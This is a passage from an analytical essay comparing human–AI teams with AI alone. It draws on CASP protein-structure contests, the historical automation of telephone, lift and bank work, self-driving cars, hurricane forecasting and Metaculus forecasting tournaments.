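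The breakthrough came in 2020 with AlphaFold 2. CASP's main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains, assessors take one carbon atom from each amino acid and measure how far the prediction puts it from its true position. They calculate the percentage of these atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and average the four:

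GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* that AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. It scored above 90, which is about as accurate as an experiment, on 58 of the contest's 92 protein domains (the units into which assessors divide proteins). In the overall ranking, which adds up how far each group's predictions were above the average, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the next-best group scored 90.8. *Improvement of protein tertiary and quaternary structure predictions* lists that group as "Baker", David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had helped to create Foldit.

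DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 as a human group. Each week, one researcher ran the system and checked its predictions. The researchers submitted almost all of them unchanged, so AlphaFold 2 would surely have won without their help, but they did improve its predictions for a few proteins.

The AlphaFold researchers' most elaborate intervention was on an enzyme of 2,180 amino acids, far longer than the stretches they had trained AlphaFold on. The organisers had set nine parts of the enzyme as separate targets. AlphaFold's predictions scored an average of 67.4 when it folded each part separately and 76.7 when it folded the whole chain. Some regions of the long chain collapsed, which was part of the reason the second average was not higher. The researchers cut the data for each part out of the data for the full chain, folded several parts separately, and gave the results back to AlphaFold as templates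 for the whole, which raised the average to 85.4.

They then retrained AlphaFold on longer stretches of protein. The new version scored 86.5 on the same nine parts with no intervention, and they used it for later targets in the same contest. The researchers' advantage of nearly nine points over their own system lasted less than one season. Retraining removed the weakness people had found in AlphaFold, but it had not removed KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack.

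The researchers also intervened in the prediction of a transporter, a protein that carries molecules across a cell membrane and can open either inward or outward. AlphaFold's first five predictions were nearly identical, but the researchers already knew that both shapes should exist. They changed the inputs until AlphaFold produced the other shape, then automated part of that process too.

Outsiders had no chance to show what they could do with AlphaFold 2 in 2020, just as Go professionals could not use AlphaGo freely. Outsiders first got that chance at CASP in 2022, after DeepMind had released the code.

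### Single proteins after the breakthrough

No single group stood out in 2022. In *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023) found that most of the best groups used AlphaFold 2 in some way, and that at least one of the three leaders, Yang Server, was automatic.

In 2024, an automatic server came first. Several laboratories had entered both a server and a human group, so CASP's *groups analysis* allows a direct comparison of the two. The table shows average GDT_TS scores for six laboratories whose entries covered at least 83 of the same 84 protein domains.

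| Laboratory | Human group | Server | Human minus server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | 87.6 | 87.6 | 0.0 |
| Zheng | 86.8 | 87.1 | −0.3 |
| MULTICOM | 86.1 | 86.1 | 0.0 |
| Kihara | 86.0 | 83.6 | +2.4 |
| Elofsson | 85.7 | 86.3 | −0.6 |
| DeepFold | 82.3 | 81.7 | +0.6 |

Only the Kihara laboratory's human group clearly outscored its own server, and it still scored lower than the best servers. Human judgement may not explain the group's lead over the laboratory's server, because two entries from the same laboratory can use different software and amounts of computing time.

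The Elofsson entries are the cleanest test, because both used the public server for AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2. Elofsson (2025) explains in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that for the human entry he generated extra predictions, then chose among them using AlphaFold's confidence scores and his own inspection of the structures. This did not significantly improve the results for single proteins or for complexes of several proteins. The server entry's small lead in the table came from two domains where its first-choice prediction happened to be better.

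There was also little left to improve. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, found that at least one group predicted the overall fold correctly for every target. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that for most single proteins, predictions already agree with the measured structures about as closely as experimental error allows. As with the draws in correspondence chess, a small human contribution could therefore go undetected. It would matter little in practice, since an expert can add nothing useful to a predicted structure that is already as accurate as the experiment.

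But experts were still improving on AlphaFold. The best server, from the Yang laboratory, scored 1.3 points more than the AlphaFold 3 server. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that its builders had put much of their effort into the alignments, the lists of related sequences from which AlphaFold infers which parts of a protein touch. People had moved from correcting individual predictions to building better systems around AlphaFold, much as chess players had moved from choosing moves to configuring engines. By 2024, single-protein prediction was in its AI period on the narrow definition, but people were still contributing if designing the system counts as part of the domain.

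### Complexes and antibodies

Experts had more room to improve predictions of complexes, in which several proteins bind together. Assessors score these predictions with DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a prediction captures the surfaces where the proteins meet. A score of 0.23 counts as acceptable.

*Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that the best groups significantly outperformed AlphaFold on its default settings. These groups gave AlphaFold better alignments, cut proteins down to the relevant part, and generated large numbers of predictions to choose from. However, software could do much of this. In the main round, the automatic entry MULTICOM_AI ranked above the same laboratory's MULTICOM_human, although the difference was not significant.

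The expert technique of trimming a protein before modelling it had been automated. For a complex of the human protein LRRK2 and a smaller partner, the Yang laboratory scored about 0.4 when it modelled the whole of LRRK2 and above 0.75 when it modelled only the 154 amino acids around the point of contact. Experimenters often trim proteins in the same way, but the laboratory's automatic server also submitted a trimmed version, so an expert no longer had to look at each case.

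More computing could also replace some expertise. Elofsson found that AlphaFold 2 matched AlphaFold 3 on complexes when it generated thousands of predictions per target. Zhang and colleagues worried that CASP was turning into a competition of scale. By the budget test, replacing expertise with computing would move the prediction of complexes towards the AI period.

Antibodies were different because they have no long shared evolutionary history with their targets, so alignments reveal little about where the two touch. Of the eight antibody–target complexes in the 2024 contest, a human group called kozakovvajda made acceptable predictions for five, and ClusPro, the same laboratory's automatic server, did so for three. Zhang and colleagues also ran AlphaFold 3 from 1,000 random starting points, which gave 5,000 predictions per complex. The highest-confidence prediction for each complex had an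 average DockQ of about 0.27, compared with 0.47 for the best group.

This is the best evidence at CASP that experts could beat AlphaFold even when it had far more computing time than usual. But much of their advantage came from their method. They used an older, physics-based program to try billions of ways of fitting the two molecules together, then refined the most promising with simulations and AlphaFold. Comparing the group with its own server is the fairest way to measure what people added beyond this method, but they differed on two complexes out of eight, which could easily be luck.

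A person who could recognise a good prediction would still have been very useful. AlphaFold 3's 5,000 attempts included a decent structure (a DockQ of at least 0.49) for five of the eight complexes, but selecting by its confidence scores found one for only two. The selection rules that Shi and colleagues tested also missed decent structures, and Elofsson's experience suggests that inspecting the predictions by eye doesn't solve the problem either.

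### RNA and drug molecules

Experts kept their clearest lead in predicting the structure of RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. Far fewer RNA structures are known than protein structures, so AI has less to learn from. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* compares predictions with the best template, the most similar structure already known. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, servers in earlier contests scored 0.067 below the template on average. In 2024, they scored 0.022 above it, but still below models made with human guidance. RNA structure prediction was therefore still in its cyborg period four years after the breakthrough for proteins.

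Predicting how small, drug-like molecules attach to proteins looks more like a case where AI skipped the cyborg period. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran for comparison, comfortably beat every group that took part. But this doesn't rule out that experts using AlphaFold 3 could have done better than AlphaFold 3 alone. During the contest, its public server accepted only a few standard molecules, so Elofsson had to substitute the most similar one available, then fit the real molecule in its place.

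### The 2026 contest

The organisers designed the latest contest, CASP17, around the remaining weaknesses. CASP (2026) described the 2024 results as a possible "performance plateau" and gave antibodies and other immune complexes a category of their own. Human experts were still active in the field, and CASP counted 195 expert groups and 74 servers among those registered.

*我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gives some of the results from 30 November. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins and for immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among their answers. The rankings do not show whether experts also improved individual predictions. Finding out would require comparing human and automatic entries built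 on the same system, as in Elofsson's test.

AI may also take over the work of preparing AlphaFold's inputs, which had given the best groups their advantage. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) describes an AI agent that reorganises the sequence alignments for AlphaFold 3, runs it, and decides what to try next. In the blind version of the test, the agent gets AlphaFold's predictions and confidence scores but not the true structure, so it has to choose its final answer without being able to check its accuracy, as experts at CASP do. If agents learn to do this work as well as the experts, people will lose the main way they still improved on AlphaFold in 2024.

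## How quickly did earlier machines replace people once they worked?

Earlier machines often took decades to replace people whose work they could already do. By 1917, AT&T, then the dominant US telephone company, had a machine that could connect local calls about as well as its operators did, but the company didn't close its last manual exchange until 1978.

Unlike the contests in chess and protein structure prediction, the history of jobs mostly shows when machines came to do most of the work in practice (the adoption transition). It is a poor guide to whether teams performed best, because companies recorded costs, service and staff numbers but seldom compared people, machines and teams on the same task.

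| Work | When a machine could do it | What happened to the people | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting local telephone calls | About 1917, in large US cities | Machines served 60% of AT&T's telephones by 1940 and all of them by 1978 | 23 years to reach 60%, 61 years to finish |
| Operating lifts | 1900 or 1950, depending on the definition | The number of US operators fell by about 60% between 1950 and 1970 | 70 or 20 years |
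| Serving bank customers | From 1969, for cash only | US teller numbers did not fall for long until after 2010 | About 40 years |
| Calculating by hand | 1946 | The job had almost disappeared by about 1970 | About 25 years |

### Telephone switching

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces how AT&T replaced telephone operators with machines. At a manual exchange, an operator asked callers whom they wanted and plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect them. In large cities, a second operator usually completed the call. Almon Strowger invented the first automatic switch in 1889. In later versions, each turn of a telephone's dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors until the circuit was complete.

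For the first 28 of the 89 years between Strowger's invention and the last manual exchange, automatic equipment was not good enough, so only the other 61 were a delay in adoption. AT&T's pilot tests in the early 1900s found that the equipment neither saved much money nor gave better service. The company tested it almost continuously from 1907, and the equipment took another decade to match operators on speed and errors. In 1917, AT&T's engineers recommended automatic switching for large cities, where they expected it to cut the number of operators needed by 70–80%. The first AT&T customers to dial their own calls were in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

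Even 1917 is only a rough date for the performance transition. AT&T's engineers still preferred operators in smaller cities with a single exchange, and the machines handled only local calls. Operators continued to connect long-distance calls, look up numbers and deal with emergencies. The network therefore used both people and machines for decades, but they handled different calls. Nobody tested whether an operator could improve on the machine's handling of a local call.

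### One city at a time

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, combined AT&T's records with reports from more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find out when each city changed to dial telephones. They found 688 US cities that had made at least one such change by April 1940. An exchange usually needed two or three years of preparation, but the change itself took a few minutes, as workers cut the wires to the manual switchboard and connected the new equipment. Most cities with fewer than 100,000 people changed over all at once.

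Machines served 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Large cities switched first. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least partly changed over, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. But similar cities could switch many years apart, because managers at AT&T's regional companies decided when to convert. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until March 1939.

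The Great Depression slowed AT&T's conversion to automatic exchanges, and a copper shortage almost stopped it during the Second World War. Neither lasted long enough to explain why the last exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, stayed manual until June 1978. Conversion was also slow in Britain and Australia, where state postal services ran the telephones. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

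### Why AT&T moved slowly

AT&T had money, made its own equipment and knew the technology well, which rules out several common reasons for delay. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the first obstacle was the number of other tasks that depended on operators. The operator who took a call also timed it, wrote the billing ticket and helped callers who had trouble. Once a machine made the connection, the company needed other ways to do these jobs, plus new handsets, new directories, mechanics to maintain the switches and sometimes a new building.

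Telephone numbers also had to change. In large cities, callers had asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, but a dial had only numbers. AT&T printed letters beside the numbers so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. It then had to teach the public to dial, through newspapers, radio, cinema previews and demonstrations. Some customers resented doing the operator's work themselves.

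Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how links between tasks can make a good machine unprofitable. A firm has several activities, and each combines a task of its own with one task that all the activities share, such as switching. The cost of an activity is

g = 1 − ½α(γ₀ + γᵢ) − βm

Here γ₀ is 1 if the firm has automated the shared task and 0 if not, and γᵢ is the same for the activity's own task. The variable m is 1 if the two tasks match, meaning that people do both or machines do both, and 0 otherwise. The firm saves α if it automates both tasks, and it also saves β whenever the tasks match.

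Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. With people doing both tasks, the activity costs 0.85. If the firm automates only the shared task, it saves 0.10 but loses the 0.15 that came from matching, so the cost rises to 0.90. If it automates both, the cost falls to 0.65. Automating the shared task alone raises costs whenever β is more than half of α, even though the machine does that task more cheaply than a person. In that case, the firm has to automate both tasks together, and pay for both, before it gains anything.

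The model assumes that matching has a value but does not measure that value. The evidence for the links comes mostly from AT&T's archives, with some support from census records. After a city changed over, its telephone companies employed fewer electricians and more electrical engineers, clerks and mechanics, as one would expect if the whole exchange had to reorganise.

These links help to explain the slow start, but not why the change took another 59 years after Norfolk. For that, Feigenbaum and Gross point to the size of local markets. An exchange area with Q subscribers has

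Q(Q − 1) / 2

possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have about a billion. In a large city, operators had to learn more positions on the switchboard and pass calls through more hands. If the cost of manual switching rises in line with possible connections, a city with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much by automating. A small town might save too little to pay for the equipment, and would have to wait until it grew or the equipment improved.

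The formula probably exaggerates how fast costs rose, because most possible connections are never used. Between 1902 and 1937, the number of US telephones grew about tenfold, while calls grew only sixfold and employment fivefold, though machines were doing part of the work by the end. The order in which cities changed over still supports the basic argument, because population explained far more of the timing than wages, education or union activity did.

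Regulation had mixed effects. AT&T needed approval to change its prices, and Congress held hearings about the operators' jobs. But regulators set prices that allowed the company a fixed return on its capital, which rewarded it for buying expensive equipment. Several newspapers reported that telephone charges went up to pay for the dial system. The effect of competition is less clear, because rivals might have pushed AT&T to automate sooner or might have split the market into pieces too small to justify the investment.

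### What happened to the operators

The number of telephone operators kept growing for years after the machines arrived. The industry employed about 135,000 in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, when machines served almost a third of AT&T's telephones. In 1940, when machines served 60%, it still employed 153,000.

The growth is even more striking over a longer period. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* includes operators in every industry, including those at hotel and office switchboards, so its totals are higher. It lists 214,000 operators in 1940, about 370,000 in 1950 and 420,000 in 1970. The 1970 total was higher than in any earlier census, eight years before AT&T closed its last manual exchange. Machines had taken over the local calls, but operators' other work had grown substantially.

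In each city, by contrast, the effect was sudden. AT&T mainly hired young, white, American-born women as operators, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the number of them in the job fell by 50–80% immediately after a changeover. In their other paper, they estimate that the total number of operators fell by nearly half. The remaining work was harder and went to older, more experienced women. In the months before a changeover, exchanges had to hire temporary operators for jobs that were about to disappear.

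Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual operators using family trees from a genealogy website, which let them trace women who had changed their names when they married. They compared operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhood, in cities that had switched to machines and cities that had not. Ten years later, operators in the cities with machines were eight percentage points less likely to have the same job, a fall of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about seven points less likely to be working at all. Operators who found other work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

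These averages would probably have been worse if operators had normally stayed longer. Up to 40% left each year anyway, so an exchange could cut many of its staff by not replacing those who left. For a US government survey published in 1933, interviewers spoke to 78 women in two cities who had lost their jobs to the machines. After a year, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had jobs elsewhere, and the other 27 were in neither group.

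Younger women who had not yet started work did better. Their employment rate did not fall after a changeover, because more of them became secretaries, typists or restaurant staff. When employers stop hiring for a job, people who would have taken it later may have time to choose other work, while those already in it bear most of the loss.

### Lift operators and the passengers' trust

The dates for lifts are harder to establish. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, dates the first driverless lift to 1900 and reports that people walked in, looked for the operator and walked straight out. He says automatic lifts took more than 50 years to become common. The Health Care Blog quotes Stephen Nichols, a lift engineer, who says the first lift without an operator opened in a Dallas office building in 1950, after the introduction of buttons in 1892, electronic signal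 control in 1924 and automatic doors in 1948.

If the second set of dates is right, lifts that could serve a busy building without an operator arrived just before operators began to disappear, so distrust may explain much less of the delay. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* reports that operators were kept both because they still carried out essential tasks and because they made passengers feel safe.

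As with telephones, employment rose before it fell. The U.S. Census Bureau counted about 25,000 lift operators in 1910, 87,000 in 1940 and 95,000 in 1950, then 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970.

A strike may have hastened the replacement of lift operators. New York's operators stopped work in September 1945, and *Lift Workers' Strike* (Timaru Herald, 1945) reported that both sides had agreed to arbitration by the fifth day. Henn says that the strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost $100 million in lost taxes. Building owners demanded a change, and the lift companies tried to win over the public with advertisements that showed children pressing the buttons and grandmothers riding safely. A recorded voice told passengers what to do, and a large red button let them stop the lift. But automatic doors arrived just three years after the strike, so it is hard to tell whether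 owners' impatience or better equipment did more to speed up the change.

Lift operators had also provided some security, which the machinery did not replace. In a 1953 press cutting in the Pessimists Archive, a union leader told tenants that operators prevented robberies and assaults, and that removing them would not lower rents. Ten years later, according to Realtime1960s, another union leader put the number of operators in New York at 10,000, down from 35,000 in 1950. Some women would not get into an empty lift, and some newer buildings had installed television cameras. The unions had an interest in making these arguments, but passengers evidently shared some of the worry about safety.

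Machines rarely end a whole occupation. Quartz's *Over the last 60 years, automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation* describes research by the economist James Bessen, who found that of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census, only lift operator had disappeared mainly because of automation. Histories of automation tend to pick out such cases, which makes complete replacement seem more common than it is.

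### Bank tellers after the cash machine

Bessen's best-known example is the bank teller. The first US cash machine appeared in 1969, and there were about 100,000 by 1990 and 400,000 by 2015, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). Bessen's figures in *Toil and Technology* (2015) showed that teller numbers held steady or rose slightly as the machines spread. He argued that technology was moving workers to new jobs rather than replacing them entirely.

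Bessen gives the reason in an interview quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*. Cash machines cut the number of tellers at the average urban branch from about 21 to about 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. They needed about 62% more branches to employ the same number of tellers as before. Bessen also credits deregulation, which made it easier to open branches.

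The evidence supports Bessen's claim that cash machines did not reduce the number of bank tellers, but gives less support to the idea that they increased it. The University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine* puts the number at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010, which suggests that it doubled as the machines spread. But Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes employment as broadly stable between 1980 and 2010. If both are right, most of the growth came in the 1970s, before cash machines were common. Census figures also show that the number of tellers nearly doubled in the 1960s, when there were hardly any machines.

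The cash machine took over only the part of the teller's job that involved handing out and taking in cash. Tellers kept doing the rest until another technology could do it. Their numbers have fallen sharply since about 2010, as customers have used their phones to pay bills, move money and deposit cheques.

### Human computers

Before electronic computers, astronomers, engineers and armies employed people called "computers" to do long calculations by hand. The US Army presented ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, in February 1946. It could calculate the path of an artillery shell in about half a minute, while a person with a desk calculator needed many hours. By about 1970, the job of human computer had almost disappeared.

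Machines took around 25 years to replace human computers, and most of that time went on building enough machines and making them cheaper and more reliable. Less had to change around the work than at a telephone exchange, because an engineer still sent off a set of equations and got back a table of numbers, whether a person or a machine had done the arithmetic. Some of the human computers moved to the new machines, and six of them became ENIAC's first programmers. Trust in the machines still took time to build. In 1962, before his orbital flight, the astronaut John Glenn asked that the mathematician Katherine Johnson check the computer's figures by hand.

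Feigenbaum and Gross list other technologies that spread quickly because people could use them without reorganising much else. Farmers planted hybrid corn in much the same way as ordinary corn, and doctors could prescribe antibiotics without changing how they practised medicine.

### Driving

Driving is a current example, and companies have taken two routes to automating it. In 2015, Tesla released Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed while the driver watches the road. Other carmakers sell similar systems, and drivers have now supervised partly automated cars for over a decade.

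Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, chose to skip the team stage. In 2012, Google let some employees use a system that drove on motorways under their supervision. They had agreed to pay attention, but some soon stopped watching the road. The company dropped that product and focused on cars that would never need a passenger to take over. In 2020, it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area.

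In terms of the override condition, a driver who has stopped watching corrects very few of the car's errors. A better system can make this worse, because the less often it needs help, the harder it is for the driver to stay alert. The failure of Google's employees shows that one kind of team, with ordinary people and little to do, worked badly. It doesn't prove that a supervised car is less safe than a driverless one. Waymo skipped the supervised stage for its customers, but only after years of testing with trained safety drivers.

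Waymo still uses people to help its cars. If a car meets something confusing, such as a blocked road, it can contact remote staff for information or a suggested route while its software keeps driving. A few people can support many machines, as with the telephone operators who handled difficult calls.

Comparisons of Waymo's crash rate with that of ordinary drivers leave out the human–AI team, a driver supervising a partly automated car. Adding the team's crash rate would not show whether Waymo is safer than the team, because drivers use supervised systems mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

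Adoption also depends on building the cars, getting permission to run them, and winning public confidence. Cotra and Lee discussed the first two obstacles. When Henn told the story of the driverless lift in 2015, Google's designers were already studying it to avoid a similar wait.

### Which delays apply to software?

A company can copy a program to every office it has in a day, which removes one of the main causes of delay in these cases. AT&T had to install new switches in each exchange, and the smallest towns waited longest because they had the least to gain from the expense. In Feigenbaum and Gross's account, a firm automates when the fixed cost F is less than the saving on each unit of output multiplied by the number of units, Q:

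F < (c − c′)Q

Here c is the cost of a unit when people do the work, and c′ is the cost when a machine does it. Software can be copied, which makes F much smaller, so small offices should not have to wait decades longer than large ones. The 38 years that AT&T took to convert the last 40% of its telephones are therefore a poor guide to software, but a better one to robots and cars, which someone has to build one at a time.

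However, F also includes the cost of retraining staff and changing how they work, which copying does not reduce. If a program saves $2 per case, an office with 500 cases a year saves $1,000 a year. That may not cover the cost of the time its staff spend learning the program, even if the program itself is free.

Old equipment can be a smaller obstacle to AI than it was to earlier machines. A firm that has just bought a manual switchboard may want to use it until it wears out. A firm has less to write off when new software runs on the computers it already owns, although old databases and programs can be as hard to replace as a switchboard.

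The problem of linked tasks applies to software almost as much as to machinery. When the US tax authority began processing returns by computer in the 1960s, it had to introduce a new system of taxpayer numbers, move work from local branches to central offices and review its entire organisation. Shops that adopted barcode scanners in the 1970s needed new systems to track stock, and they needed suppliers to print the codes. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a distinction between AI that fits into an existing process, such as checking payments for fraud, and AI that is useful only after a firm has redesigned the process around it. They note that companies adopted the first kind fairly quickly, and that AI spread more slowly in work such as drug discovery.

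An AI system that takes the same requests as an employee and returns the same kind of result should therefore spread faster than Strowger's switch did. A coding agent, for example, can work with the files and tests that programmers already use. AI that can also do the surrounding tasks would weaken the obstacle further, since a firm could automate them together instead of losing the benefit of matching. None of the earlier machines could do the surrounding tasks; a telephone switch, for instance, could not write the bill or teach the customer to dial.

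Law can delay software for just as long as it delays hardware. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* credits much of the growth in cash machines to a law that protected customers if someone stole or misused their cards. It credits the later spread of phone banking to another law on handling cheques. Banks already had the technology, but customers needed to know who would bear the loss. Software that gives medical or legal advice raises the same question. Every office has to wait until a regulator approves the program, but one approval can cover them all, so the change may then be very fast.

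Trust matters most when customers can see that the operator or driver is gone, as in a lift or a taxi. Few bank customers know or care whether a person or a program checked their payment for fraud. Where people do care, identical copies can raise or lower trust. Passengers who have used one automatic lift safely may be willing to try another, but an error in a widely copied program can occur everywhere at once and give customers reason to distrust every copy.

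## How fast has the change been in forecasting and mathematics?

In about two years, AI went from clearly trailing the best people in forecasting and mathematics to matching or beating them. The evidence on human–AI teams is strongest for hurricane forecasting, where experts already worked with computer models, and weakest for mathematics, where nobody appears to have published a study comparing such teams with AI alone.

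### Hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center publishes an official forecast of each storm's path, or track, and strength. To produce it, meteorologists use computer models as guidance and allow for each model's biases, as The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes* explains. Comparing the official forecast with a single model's forecast therefore means comparing a human–machine team with a machine.

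Google DeepMind introduced a hurricane model in June 2025. Semafor's *Google weather AI’s ‘gobsmacking’ hurricane forecasts* (2025) reported that in its first season it was the most accurate of 11 models and outperformed the official forecast, which a human–AI team produces. A week before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica that October, the models disagreed about its path. DeepMind's correctly predicted both the path and the storm's Category 5 strength, according to Michigan Public (2025).

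DeepMind's model kept its lead in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, covering the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through September 6. The model's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones. Because one season contains few storms, a model could win once by luck, but luck is less likely to explain two wins in a row.

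The Center's forecasters could see DeepMind's predictions, so they could have come close to its accuracy by copying them. They didn't, partly because a model's predicted track can swing one way and then back again within 12 hours, and officials planning an evacuation need a stable forecast. The Center therefore moves its track gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy. In terms of the override condition, its forecasters spoil a right answer whenever they hold back from a shift that turns out to be real.

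When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had much lower track errors than the Center over the whole storm, but its forecasts jumped around. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner, with steadier timing. Track forecasting has entered its AI period if measured by average error, but the team's forecasts may still be more useful to someone deciding whether to evacuate.

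DeepMind only matched the official forecast on storm strength. The best strength forecasts came from HCCA, a program that blends the most accurate models and corrects their biases as the season goes on. Much of a forecaster's work is weighing models against each other and correcting their biases, so software has taken over part of the forecasters' contribution here too.

It is unclear how long forecasters had been improving on their models before 2025. Local 10 describes HCCA, an automatic blend of models, as the former gold standard for track forecasts, so the forecasters' lead over it may have been small. They abruptly lost whatever lead they had. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that would normally take about a decade. Forecasters had also had only one season to learn the new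 model's weaknesses, compared with years for the older models.

### Elections, oil prices and other events

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a regular contest between its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and AI systems ("bots") that must answer without human help. A typical question asks how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in the next quarter. Metaculus hides the Pros' answers from the bots. It then combines ten Pros' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far.

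| Contest | Pros' lead (points per question) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| January–April 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The scoring is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means the Pros gave about 22% more probability to what happened, such as 61% instead of 50%. A lead of 0.26 points means about 0.3% more. Metaculus did not compare the two groups in the second half of 2025, so the drop may have been less sudden than it appears in the table.

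The best individual forecasters are still people. In the first contest of 2026, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in the summer contest four did. Combining forecasts helps the bots more than it helps people, perhaps because the bots' forecasts contain more errors that cancel out. But adding weaker bots doesn't help. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12 points.

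*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that human forecasters, including the Pros, also use language models. Nobody has measured how much each Pro relied on AI in these contests. But if most of them relied on it, the table shows a human–AI team's lead over AI alone shrinking from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year, as we would expect at the end of a cyborg period.

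Other evidence points to a similar date. ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, compares AI with "superforecasters", people whose forecasts have been exceptionally accurate. Its organisers had projected from past progress that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI probably already had.

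Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' scores date from July 2024, when they were working largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. But its objection matters here because people do better when they discuss a question in a group than when they work alone, and forecasters now have much better AI to help them than in 2024. A benchmark that leaves out both advantages can show that AI has caught up with individuals, which happens before it catches up with teams. The Metaculus contests are better evidence because the Pros answered the same new questions as the bots.

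On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions all closed within four months. A forecaster at Mantic, a British AI start-up, thinks people still have an edge on questions about events several years away, but that will take years to test.

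AI's advantage over human forecasters is now much larger in cost than in accuracy. According to the same article, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Someone with $1,000 to spend, as in Gavenčiak's budget test, could not afford the superforecasters. A buyer with a lot at stake might still pay for both if the superforecasters improved the forecast.

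### Do people improve a bot's forecasts?

The most direct test is a small pilot by Ming (2026), *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, and put them in groups of three, some with a language model and some without. Each person forecast ten questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. Four language models also answered the questions alone.

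Ming used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability a forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The table multiplies the score by 100, and lower scores are better.

| Forecasters | Number | Error |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly took the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
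| People who used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | 4 | 5.5 |
| AI alone, best two models | 2 | 4.6 |
| Betting market | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people who had AI had an average error of about 13.6, only slightly better than people without it and far worse than the models. This is the usual result of such experiments, including the Kickstarter contest described earlier.

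Nine people did better than every model. They tended to ask what could upset the expected outcome, and left the data to the AI. But Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, based on how they had worked, and nine is a small sample. The nine people's advantage over the average model was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and their lead over the best model, which they would have to beat to show synergy, was smaller. The pilot suggests that a minority of people could still improve on AI in the winter of 2025–26, but confirming this would require choosing those people in advance.

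An earlier study, *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), found that giving people GPT-4 Turbo as an assistant raised their forecasting accuracy by 24–28%. This shows augmentation, meaning that people did better with AI than without it, but not synergy, which would require the team to beat the AI alone as well.

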